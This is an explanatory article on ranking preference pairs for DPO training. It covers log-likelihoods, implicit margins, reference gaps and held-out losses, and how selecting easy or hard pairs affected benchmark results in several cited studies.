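# Ranking preference pairs by a model's own likelihoods, and whether hard pairs align models better than easy ones

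## What is a preference pair, and how does a model learn from it?

Preference training is one of the last stages in building a chat assistant's language model. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on example answers so that it follows instructions. In preference training, they train it on pairs of answers to the same request, with the better answer in each pair labeled. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this stage as mostly about style and about preferences that people find hard to quantify.

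A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled better (the chosen response) and one labelled worse (the rejected response). In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish, with every sentence starting with the letter g. The chosen response opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and starts every line with g. The rejected response opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides" and doesn't follow the rule. GPT-4.5-Preview wrote both, the first from the prompt with the rule and the second from the same prompt without it. The finished pair keeps the prompt with the rule, so the responses can be labelled without judging which poem is more beautiful.

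Most pairs have no such rule to check, so people or a strong language model must compare the responses. "Chosen" then means only better than the other response. Both may be wrong, or both right, and Lambert notes that a model can still learn from the comparison. The labels are also noisy. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) point out in *RewardBench* that annotators disagree so often on two well-known sets of human comparisons that no predictor is likely to match much more than 60 to 70% of the labels.

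### The log-likelihood of a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever text has come so far. The same machinery can score a text that somebody else wrote. One feeds the model the prompt and the response together, reads off the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next, and multiplies these probabilities. A product of several hundred numbers below one is tiny, so in practice people add logarithms instead:

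$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, and $\pi$ the model. The sum is the response's log-likelihood. For example, if a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.09, and its log-likelihood is about −2.41. A log-likelihood is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a more probable response.

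Each additional token lowers the sum, so long responses usually score below short ones whatever their content. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the log-likelihood per token (−0.80 in the example), which allows a fairer comparison between responses of different lengths. Neither number measures the quality of a response, and a wrong answer in familiar phrasing can easily be more probable than a correct one in an unusual format.

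### From comparisons to rewards

To train on comparisons one needs some rule that links the quality of two responses to the chance that a judge picks the first. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden number, its reward $r$, and that

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

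where $\succ$ stands for "is preferred to" and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With equal rewards each response wins half the time. A difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Only the difference counts: add 100 to both rewards and the probability stays where it was.

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses this rule to fit a separate reward model, a network that outputs a score for any response. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score highly. This works, but it is laborious, and it keeps four models in memory at once, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

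### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the reward model. Their method, DPO, needs two language models. The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the model in training. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model as it stood before preference training, normally one that already follows instructions, and its weights stay frozen. The derivation starts from the same goal as RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without straying far from the reference model:

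$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and the constant $\beta$ (beta) sets the price of moving. For any given reward, this problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

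In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards responses with a high reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is out of the question. But take logarithms on both sides and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

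The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so the term cancels. What is left expresses the probability of a preference label purely in terms of likelihoods, which any language model can supply. The DPO loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of that probability, with $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one:

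$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_c) - \hat r(y_r)\big), \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta \big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The implicit reward of a response, $\hat r(y)$, is beta times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability of that response to the reference model's. It is called implicit because no separate network produces it. The implicit margin of a pair is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. The loss is about 0.05 at a margin of 3 and about 3.05 at a margin of −3. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, which pushes the margins up.

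Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*, write the same quantity in another order, which makes plain what DPO does and doesn't ask for:

$$\text{margin} = \beta \Big( \big[\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big] - \big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)\big] \Big)$$

The implicit margin is the policy's log-likelihood gap between the chosen and rejected responses minus the reference model's gap, multiplied by beta. It therefore measures how much the gap has changed from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-likelihood of −120 and the rejected one −100, and after some training the policy gives −118 and −108. The gap has moved from −20 to −10, so with a beta of 0.1 the implicit margin is +1. This counts as a success under the loss, although the policy is still more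 likely to produce the rejected response.

The example also shows how beta scales the margin. A margin of 1 requires the log-likelihood gap to shift by 10 when beta is 0.1, and by 100 when beta is 0.01. A small beta therefore lets the policy move further from the reference model, and raw margins from experiments with different betas can't be compared directly.

At the start of training, the policy is a copy of the reference model. Every ratio between their probabilities is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so every implicit reward and margin is zero. The loss is therefore 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) on every pair, whether or not its label is right, and the first update gives all pairs equal weight. Implicit margins can't rank pairs until the policy has had some training, but the reference model's log-likelihoods can rank them from the start because they already differ between the two responses.

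In the original DPO recipe, Rafailov and colleagues sample both responses from the reference model and then collect preference labels for them. Most people who use DPO instead take a public dataset full of text that other models wrote and that their own model might hardly ever produce. When the model that wrote the responses isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning on the chosen responses and using the result as the reference model, which reduces the mismatch.

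DPO still spread quickly. Lambert lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models whose developers used it or a variant. He reads the comparisons as slightly favoring reinforcement learning, and thinks DPO remains in use because it is simple and takes little compute. DPO also learns from a fixed set of pairs, so its results depend heavily on which pairs the set contains.

### UltraFeedback and the benchmarks

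Much of the research on choosing pairs uses the *UltraFeedback* dataset. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) drew four models at random from a pool of 17 for each of 63,967 prompts and collected a response from each model. GPT-4 then scored the responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

DPO needs pairs rather than sets of four responses, so most experiments use a "binarized" version, which takes the highest-scored response as chosen and one of the other three at random as rejected. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports 61,100 pairs for training and 2,000 for testing in this version, while other papers give a total of 64,000. Because the rejected response is picked at random, it may score almost as high as the chosen one or be the worst of the four.

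The labels also reflect GPT-4's judgment of quality. *Helpful or Safe?* re-scored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with other models. Two general-purpose reward models matched the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, but a scorer trained to judge safety matched only 45.2%, below the 50% expected by chance. When scorers rank a pair differently, its single label can match only one of the rankings.

The experiments repeatedly use four benchmarks from 2023 and 2024. Those that need a judge usually use a version of GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed.

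- **AlpacaEval 2** has 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and the win rate is the average probability that it picks the tested model's. Long answers do well with this judge: Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, moved one model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% just by asking it for more detail instead of brevity. Their length-controlled win rate uses a regression to estimate the result if both answers had been equally long, and it cut that swing to between 41.9% and 51.6%.
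- **MT-Bench** has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. GPT-4 grades the answers out of ten. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.
- **Arena-Hard** has 500 difficult prompts, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, filtered from 200,000 that users had typed into a public site for comparing chatbots. A judge model compares each answer with one from an early GPT-4, twice, with the order swapped.
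- **RewardBench** requires no writing. It supplies about 3,000 prompts with a chosen and a rejected response, and counts how often a reward model scores the chosen one higher. There is no judge at test time, and a model trained with DPO can take part through its implicit rewards. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a harder successor on which models score about 20 points lower.

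Some of these benchmarks distinguish between models better than others. Li and colleagues compared 20 leading models and measured the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals didn't overlap on each benchmark. The share was 87.4% on Arena-Hard, 83.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval, and 22.6% on MT-Bench, so a gain of a tenth of a point on MT-Bench is weak evidence by itself. RewardBench is limited in a different way, because a model may rank other people's answers well and still write poor ones.

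### Which pairs?

In *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment typical of the field. They trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with DPO, once on all the UltraFeedback pairs and again on subsets chosen using the reference model's log-likelihoods, and compared the results on MT-Bench. Choosing pairs this way takes little extra work, because the reference model has to process every response for DPO anyway and no further labels are needed.

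It is much less obvious whether to train on all the pairs, only the easy ones or only the hard ones. A pair is easy if a model's scores already put the chosen response well ahead, and hard if the scores nearly tie or put the rejected response ahead. An easy pair probably has a correct label, but the model may have little left to learn from it. A hard pair might contain what the model lacks, or it might be mislabelled.

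## Which scores can be computed from a model's likelihoods?

Whether a pair counts as easy or hard depends on the score, and researchers have built half a dozen scores from the same few numbers. For each pair, the reference model gives two log-likelihoods, one per response, and a model that has already had some preference training gives two more. The table below lists these numbers for four invented pairs, which the scores rank in quite different orders. Beta is 0.1 throughout.

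| Pair | Chosen: tokens | Chosen: reference | Chosen: trained | Rejected: tokens | Rejected: reference | Rejected: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −80 | −70 | 100 | −120 | −140 |
| B | 100 | −100 | −98 | 100 | −102 | −101 |
| C | 100 | −150 | −149 | 100 | −90 | −64 |
| D | 200 | −200 | −180 | 50 | −50 | −45 |

### The reference gap and the perplexity difference

The simplest score needs only the reference model. Divide each response's log-likelihood by its number of tokens, written $|y|$, and subtract:

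$$\text{reference gap} = \frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{|y_c|} - \frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}{|y_r|}$$

The gap is 0.4 for pair A (−0.8 minus −1.2), 0.02 for B, −0.6 for C and 0 for D. For pair A, the per-token log-likelihoods of −0.8 and −1.2 correspond to geometric mean token probabilities of 0.45 and 0.30, so the tokens of the chosen response were typically about one and a half times as probable as those of the rejected one.

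Diwan and colleagues keep a pair if the absolute value of the gap reaches a threshold, and they try thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 2. Even at 0.5, only C passes among the four pairs, although the reference model gives C's worse-labelled response a much higher probability. They include such pairs deliberately, because they argue that a wide gap in either direction marks responses that clearly differ in quality, even when the model ranks them in the wrong order.

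Other researchers work with perplexity, which is the exponential of the negative log-likelihood per token. Its inverse, as *SimPER* (2025) points out, is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so the 0.45 and 0.30 above are inverse perplexities. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, define a perplexity difference for each pair:

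$$\text{perplexity difference} = \log \text{PPL}([x; y_c]) - \log \text{PPL}([x; y_r])$$

The logarithm of a perplexity is the negative log-likelihood per token. A positive perplexity difference therefore means the model favours the rejected response, whereas a positive reference gap means it favours the chosen one.

The average also includes the prompt's tokens, because $[x; y]$ stands for the prompt followed by the response. This only shrinks the difference when both responses are equally long, but it can create one when their lengths differ. Suppose pair D has a prompt of 100 tokens with a log-likelihood of −300. The prompt and chosen response together average −1.67 per token, and the prompt and rejected response −2.33. The perplexity difference is therefore −0.67, even though the pair's reference gap is zero. The chosen response is longer, so the improbable prompt lowers its average less.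 A very predictable prompt would shift the score in the opposite direction.

Kong and colleagues use the score to look for swapped labels, and they found that the model needs preference training first. When they deliberately flipped 20% of the labels in a dataset, the scores from a model without that training formed a single peak around zero, with clean and flipped pairs mixed together. So they train a stand-in model with DPO on a small set of pairs known to be correct (about 50 can be enough). They then take the noisy pairs with the most extreme scores, reverse the labels at the end of the range that suggests a swap, and train the model further on the pairs from both ends. Even then, the score measures only how probable a text is. Li, Zhao and Zhang (2026) object in *Aligner, Diagnose Thyself* that a method relying on perplexity difference alone has blind spots, such as text that is fluent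 but made up.

### The implicit margin

The implicit margin measures how far preference training has shifted the gap between the two responses' log-likelihoods. In pair A, training raised the chosen response's log-likelihood by 10 and lowered the rejected one's by 20, so the implicit rewards are 1.0 and −2.0 and the margin is 3.0. The margins of B and D are 0.1 and 1.5. In C, training barely moved the chosen response and made the rejected one far more probable, so the margin is −2.5.

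Every margin is zero before training begins, so scoring pairs by margin requires a trained model. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, use an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that others had already trained on preferences, together with its checkpoint from before that training. They then train different models on the selected pairs, so a pair that is hard for the selector model may not be hard for the model trained on it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, instead score pairs with the model they plan to train, after a short warm-up on the data.

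With both models fixed, beta can't change the order of the pairs, because it multiplies every implicit margin by the same number. It can change the order when the implicit margin is combined with a quantity on another scale. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, subtract the absolute implicit margin from the absolute external margin. The external margin is the difference between the scores that a separate reward model gives to the two responses. As beta approaches zero, the external margin alone sets the order, while the implicit margin dominates when beta is very large.

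SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses no reference model, defines the implicit reward differently, as beta times the policy's log-likelihood per token. The SimPO margin of a pair is therefore beta times the policy's per-token gap. If the policy is still a copy of the reference model, this margin is the reference model's per-token gap multiplied by beta.

### Easy, ambiguous and misranked pairs

People call both B and C hard, but for different reasons. B's margin of 0.1 implies a 52% chance of the observed label, so the trained model hardly distinguishes the two responses. C's margin of −2.5 implies an 8% chance, so the model strongly favors the rejected response. B is ambiguous and C is misranked, while A, with its large positive margin, is easy.

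An absolute score can't separate A from C. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sets out the margin in a way that makes the reason plain. Put the two responses in an arbitrary order, without looking at the label, and compute the margin $d$ of the first over the second. Let $Y$ be +1 if the annotator preferred the first response and −1 if the annotator preferred the second. Then

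$$\text{signed margin} = Y d, \qquad \text{absolute margin} = |d|$$

Swapping the preference label flips the sign of the signed margin but doesn't change the absolute margin. The absolute margin can therefore be used to rank unlabelled pairs, but it can't show whether a label is right.

The next table shows each score for the four pairs. A low value means a hard pair in every row except the last, where a high loss means a hard pair.

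| Score | A | B | C | D | Easiest | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference gap, signed | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.60 | 0 | A | C |
| Reference gap, absolute | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0 | C | D |
| Implicit margin, signed | 3.0 | 0.1 | −2.5 | 1.5 | A | C |
| Implicit margin, absolute | 3.0 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | A | B |
| Implicit margin per token, signed | 0.030 | 0.001 | −0.025 | 0 | A | C |
| Implicit margin per token, absolute | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.025 | 0 | A | D |
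| DPO loss | 0.05 | 0.64 | 2.58 | 0.20 | A | C |

Pair C is the clearest by absolute reference gap but the hardest by signed margin. Pair B is the hardest by absolute margin. So a researcher who trains on the clearest pairs and one who trains on the hardest could both begin with C.

A paper's wording doesn't always make clear which kind of score it uses. Qi and colleagues describe pairs with a small margin as boundary cases, where the model is unsure which response is better, and this description fits B. But they explain in a footnote that they rank by the signed margin, not its absolute value, so their procedure picks C first and reaches B only after the misranked pairs run out.

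Huang and colleagues describe a pair from a public dataset in which the rejected response held the correct answer. A reward model wrongly scored the chosen response 6.2 higher, while the language model's implicit margin of −5.5 correctly favored the rejected one. If pairs rank higher for having large external margins and small implicit ones, subtracting the signed margins gives this pair 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, almost seven times the dataset's average, and puts it near the top of the list for training. With absolute values the pair gets 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3, which is why Huang and colleagues prefer them. However, a correctly labeled pair that the model badly misranks gets the same low score.

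A training method can also handle the three cases separately. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats each pair's label as possibly clean, flipped or tied. A high signed margin is evidence that the label is clean, a low one that it is flipped, and one near the centre that the pair is tied. Because the scale of the margins drifts during training, the method first standardises each margin by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation.

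Standardising also moves the dividing line from zero to the mean margin. If the four example pairs were the whole sample, the mean margin would be 0.525 and the standard deviation about 2.03. B's margin of 0.1 would become −0.21, so B would count slightly towards flipped even though the model ranks it correctly, if narrowly. Clean and flipped are guesses about the label, while easy and misranked describe only a model's scores. A model can misrank a correctly labelled pair.

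### Why dividing by length changes the ranking

Pair D shows the effect of length most clearly. The reference model gives both responses a log-likelihood of −1.0 per token, so they tie. Without dividing by length, the chosen response scores −200 and the rejected one −50, a gap of −150. The summed gaps for A, B and C are 40, 2 and −60, so D becomes by far the worst misranking of the four, only because its chosen response is four times as long as its rejected one.

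The effect is also large on real data. Chen, Malladi and colleagues tested four open chat models of about 7 billion parameters, all already preference-trained, in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024). On one set of comparisons, the models gave the chosen response the higher log-likelihood per token in 53 to 54% of pairs, but the higher summed log-likelihood in only 40 to 42%. The summed figure falls below half because chosen responses tend to be longer.

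A language model generates text according to the summed log-likelihood, and Chen and colleagues note that nobody has a clear way to sample from the length-normalised, or per-token, version. A per-token ranking may therefore be a poor guide to what the model would write.

The implicit margin suffers less, because subtracting the reference model's log-likelihood removes much of the effect of length. It doesn't remove all of it. In D, training raised the log-likelihood of both responses by the same 0.1 per token. Over 200 tokens that adds up to 20, and over 50 tokens to 5, so the raw margin comes to 1.5 and D looks fairly easy. Qi and colleagues also define a margin per token:

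$$\text{margin per token} = \frac{\hat r(y_c)}{|y_c|} - \frac{\hat r(y_r)}{|y_r|}$$

D scores zero by this measure, so it changes from an easy pair to the most ambiguous of the four. The raw margin does have the advantage of being the quantity inside the DPO loss, which does not divide by length.

Qi and colleagues compared the raw and per-token margins on Skywork, a dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs. They selected the hardest 10% of pairs by each margin, trained a reward model on each selection, and tested both models on RewardBench. The raw margin gave an accuracy of 75.9% and the per-token margin 74.2%. To check that the raw margin wasn't just selecting long texts, they also trained a model on the longest 10% of pairs, and that model did substantially worse. A difference of 1.7 points on one dataset is weak evidence for the raw margin, but it suggests that dividing by length isn't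 always an improvement.

### Scores that come from extra training runs

A model's margin on a pair it has already trained on is hard to interpret. Training pushes that margin up whether or not the label deserves it, so a mislabelled pair can come to look easy. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, get around this by scoring each pair only with models that never trained on it. They split the dataset at random into two halves, train one model with DPO on each half, and use each model to compute the DPO loss on the other half:

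$$\text{held-out loss} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{model trained on other pairs})$$

They do this three times with fresh splits, which makes six models, and average the three losses that each pair receives.

With a single model, the held-out loss and the signed margin give the same order, since the loss always falls as the margin rises. A loss above 0.69 means that the model misranks the pair, and a loss close to 0.69 means that the pair is ambiguous. Averaging over several models can change the order, because a large negative margin raises the loss much more than an equally large positive margin lowers it. For example, a pair with margins of 3, 3 and −3 under three models has an average margin of 1 and an average loss of 1.05. A pair with three margins of zero has an average loss of 0.69. The first pair is therefore harder by average loss, although two of the three models rank it correctly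 by a wide margin.

Gao and colleagues actually chose the held-out loss as a substitute for another score, the learned step. This is the point in training after which a pair's margin stays above a threshold for good:

$$\text{learned step} = \min \{\, t_0 : \text{margin}_t > 0.4 \ \text{for all } t > t_0 \,\}$$

Here $t$ counts the updates to the model, which again doesn't train on the pair being scored. They use a beta of 0.01, so a margin of 0.4 requires the log-likelihood gap to be 40 larger than under the reference model. A later learned step means a harder pair. On 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback, with four models and ten training runs for each, the two scores ranked the pairs in nearly the same order. The rank correlation between a pair's average learned step and its average held-out loss was 0.92 or 0.93 for every model. This is good evidence for the substitution, at least on this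 dataset and for models of 2 to 9 billion parameters.

The loss difference, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, compares two trained models. They set aside a fifth of the preference data as a validation set, warm up the model on the rest, and obtain an auxiliary model by training on the validation set. The score is the first model's DPO loss on a pair minus the auxiliary model's:

$$\text{loss difference} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{current model}) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{auxiliary model})$$

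Pair C has a loss of 2.58 under the current model. If the auxiliary model's margin on C is −1, its loss is 1.31 and the loss difference is 1.27, which means that learning from the validation set has moved the model towards C's label. If the auxiliary margin were −4, the loss would be 4.02 and the difference −1.44, which would mean that the validation set had moved the model away from the label. The score can therefore divide misranked pairs into two groups that the margin alone wouldn't distinguish. Very easy pairs can't have a large positive score, because a loss can't go below zero. A's loss is already 0.05, so its loss difference can't exceed 0.05.

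Zhang and colleagues designed the score to approximate an influence function with less compute. An influence function uses gradients to estimate how training on one pair would change the validation loss.

### What the scores cost

In the table, a forward pass is one model processing one response, and the dataset has $N$ pairs. The held-out loss figures are based on the six models that Gao and colleagues train.

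| Score | Models it needs | Forward passes | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference gap | Reference model | 2N | None |
| Perplexity difference | One model | 2N | Preference training on a small clean set, if the aim is to find swapped labels |
| Implicit margin | Trained model and its reference model | 4N | None if a trained model is available, otherwise one run |
| Loss difference | Two trained models and the reference model | 6N | One run on the training set and one on the validation set |
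| Held-out loss | Six trained models and the reference model | 8N | Six runs on half the data each |
| Learned step | A model after every update, and the reference model | 2N per update, plus 2N | One run on other pairs |

The reference gap takes almost no extra computation for anyone using DPO, and the other scores that use the reference model can share that model's part of the computation. The learned step takes the most. The latest learned step that Gao and colleagues recorded was 948, and scoring 300 pairs after each update up to that point takes about 570,000 forward passes in a single run.

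The held-out loss needs far fewer passes, but its six training runs, each on half the dataset, equal three training passes over the whole dataset. Gao and colleagues estimate that their whole method, including the final training, takes about 8 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) counts the held-out loss among the options that need a lot of computation and recommends an external margin, the difference between the ratings that come with the dataset. Computing this margin takes only a subtraction, but someone must already have paid a judge to rate both responses.

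Published timings can make a method look faster than it is by leaving out a step. Zhang and colleagues scored 5,000 pairs with a model of about 1 billion parameters in 5 minutes on one H100, while the influence function took roughly 10 hours. The 5 minutes include the forward passes but not the training of the two models. Qi and colleagues took 83 minutes to score all of Skywork, select a tenth of it and train on that tenth, compared with 126 minutes to train on everything. They didn't have to train a selector model because a suitable one was already public. Anyone who had to run DPO on the full dataset first to get one would lose the time saved.

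## Does a large gap in the reference model's likelihoods mark a clear preference?

The reference gap takes the least compute of these scores. Diwan and colleagues tested whether a wide gap in either direction goes with a clear preference, which they measured as the absolute difference between the two responses' GPT-4 scores in UltraFeedback. They computed the gaps with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. As they raised the threshold for keeping a pair, the remaining pairs had larger score differences.

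This finding describes groups of pairs, so many wide-gap pairs could still have nearly tied scores, as long as such pairs become rarer when the threshold rises. The curve also pools gaps in both directions, so it doesn't show whether the pairs the model misranks are as clear as those it ranks correctly.

### What happened when they trained on wide-gap pairs

Diwan and colleagues ran DPO, with a beta of 0.01, on three models fine-tuned on UltraChat, a dataset of example conversations. The table gives each model's MT-Bench score after training on all the UltraFeedback pairs and after training on only those above each threshold.

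| Model | Threshold | Pairs kept | MT-Bench | Change from all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 100% | 6.96 | – |
| | 0.5 | 70% | 7.13 | +0.17 |
| | 1 | 48% | 6.97 | +0.01 |
| | 2 | 21% | 6.99 | +0.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 100% | 7.40 | – |
| | 1 | 57% | 7.77 | +0.37 |
| | 2 | 31% | 7.80 | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 100% | 7.74 | – |
| | 1 | 57% | 7.88 | +0.14 |
| | 2 | 48% | 7.85 | +0.11 |

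No subset did worse than the full dataset. Llama 3 gained substantially from selection. DPO on all the pairs raised its MT-Bench score from 6.55 to 7.40, and training on a selected subset instead increased that gain by almost half. The other gains are small. Llama 3.1's gain of 0.14 amounts to about 22 extra points across MT-Bench's 160 graded answers. Diwan and colleagues report one score per setting, with no repeated runs, and MT-Bench separates models poorly.

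The best threshold also differed for every model: 0.5 for Mistral, 2 for Llama 3 and 1 for Llama 3.1. Diwan and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off, because a higher threshold leaves clearer pairs but fewer of them. An earlier paper, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), supports the general idea. It describes filtering pairs by the estimated confidence that the chosen response is better, and a cut-off of 0.99 hurt performance on every task because it left so little data. But some of the gain may be luck if the best of two or three thresholds is picked on the same benchmark used to measure the gain.

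A more serious problem is that the table has no random subset of equal size, a control missing from much of this literature. A random 31% of the pairs might have done as well, because training on fewer pairs means fewer updates and less opportunity to overfit. The Mistral results make this plausible, since discarding 79% of the pairs left the score almost unchanged. UltraFeedback may contain more pairs than a 7-billion-parameter model needs.

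Diwan and colleagues found the largest improvements in coding, maths and reasoning, where Llama 3 gained nearly a full point and Mistral and Llama 3.1 gained about 0.4. Gains on general questions were 0.2 to 0.4. They suspect that the general questions left little room to improve because models trained on all the pairs already did well on them. However, the category gains are inconsistent with the overall scores. MT-Bench has eight categories of equal size, three of them technical, so gains of 0.4 on those three and at least 0.2 on the other five would raise the overall score by at least 0.275. The best overall gains for Mistral and Llama 3.1 were 0.17 and 0.14. The category figures may come from runs with other settings. Until the mismatch is explained, they are weak evidence that wide-gap pairs teach technical skills in particular.

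The experiment also uses GPT-4's scores to define which pairs are clear and its MT-Bench grades to judge whether training on them worked. If GPT-4 prefers some style of answer, that preference could raise both the scores and the grades.

### Are thresholds of 1 and 2 plausible?

The thresholds apply to logarithms, so they are stricter than they look. At a gap of 1, the geometric mean probability of one response's tokens is 2.7 times that of the other's, and at a gap of 2 it is 7.4 times.

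*ABC Align* (Seneque, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives a sense of the normal size of the gap. It reports the average perplexity of UltraFeedback responses under two pre-trained models. For Llama 3 8B, perplexity was 6.23 for chosen responses and 7.49 for rejected ones, and for Mistral 7B it was 6.83 and 11.76. In log-likelihood per token, the gap is about 0.18 for Llama (−1.83 versus −2.01) and 0.54 for Mistral.

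Individual pairs can differ much more than the averages do, but a log-likelihood can't rise above zero, which limits the gap. If the chosen response has a typical value of −1.83, the rejected one can't be 2 higher, and to be 2 lower it would need a perplexity of 46. Otherwise, a gap of 2 requires one response to be very predictable, with a perplexity of 2, say, and the other to have a perplexity of 15 or more. Some pairs surely look like this, but it is surprising that 31% of all pairs do under Llama 3 and 48% under Llama 3.1, since chat models wrote most of the text and fine-tuning on conversations should make such text more predictable still.

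The difference between those two percentages is also odd, because Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are closely related and both keep 57% of the pairs at a threshold of 1. Diwan and colleagues also write that Llama 3.1 gained 0.14 with less than half the data, but their table shows that gain with 57%. Forgetting to divide by length wouldn't explain the shares either, because summed log-likelihoods often differ by tens or hundreds, so a threshold of 2 would keep nearly every pair. A large part of the dataset could plausibly pass a threshold of 0.5 or 1, but the shares at 2 need checking. Anyone who wants to reuse the method would do better to set the percentage of pairs to keep than to copy the thresholds.

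### How often does the model favour the right response?

Diwan and colleagues ignore the sign of the gap, which there was already good reason to distrust. In May 2024, Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of open models, meaning the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen response the higher likelihood. They sampled 1,000 examples from each large dataset. The models are now old (GPT-2, Llama 2, the first Gemma and others from that period), and only some had been through preference training. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among 14 of them.

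| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Per token | Summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test set | Crowdworkers comparing chatbot replies | 49.5–52.9% | 45.5–46.7% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test set | Votes on Reddit | 40.6–45.3% | 23.1–24.8% |
| Alpaca Farm, ties excluded | Several human raters for each pair | 49.8–55.6% | 39.1–42.1% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise | Synthetic pairs of model outputs | 56.6–95.1% | 65.9–79.6% |

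On the first three datasets the models do about as well as chance, or worse, but on the fourth, 11 of the 14 models score above 90% per token. The sign of the gap can therefore match the labels very well on some data, but one has to test it against labels to know whether it does on a given dataset.

Preference training hardly improved per-token scores on HH-RLHF. DPO raised the Zephyr model's score from 49.5% to 50.9% and lowered Tülu 2's from 51.8% to 51.4%. Implicit margins also correlate only weakly with external margins.

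More recent results on UltraFeedback are similar. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, computed summed log-likelihoods under three versions of Llama 3 8B. Even the best version, which had already been trained on preferences with SimPO, gave the rejected response the higher likelihood in about 45% of the training pairs. After they trained a fine-tuned Llama 3 with DPO, it ranked 55.9% of the evaluation pairs correctly.

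### Why DPO seldom corrects a ranking

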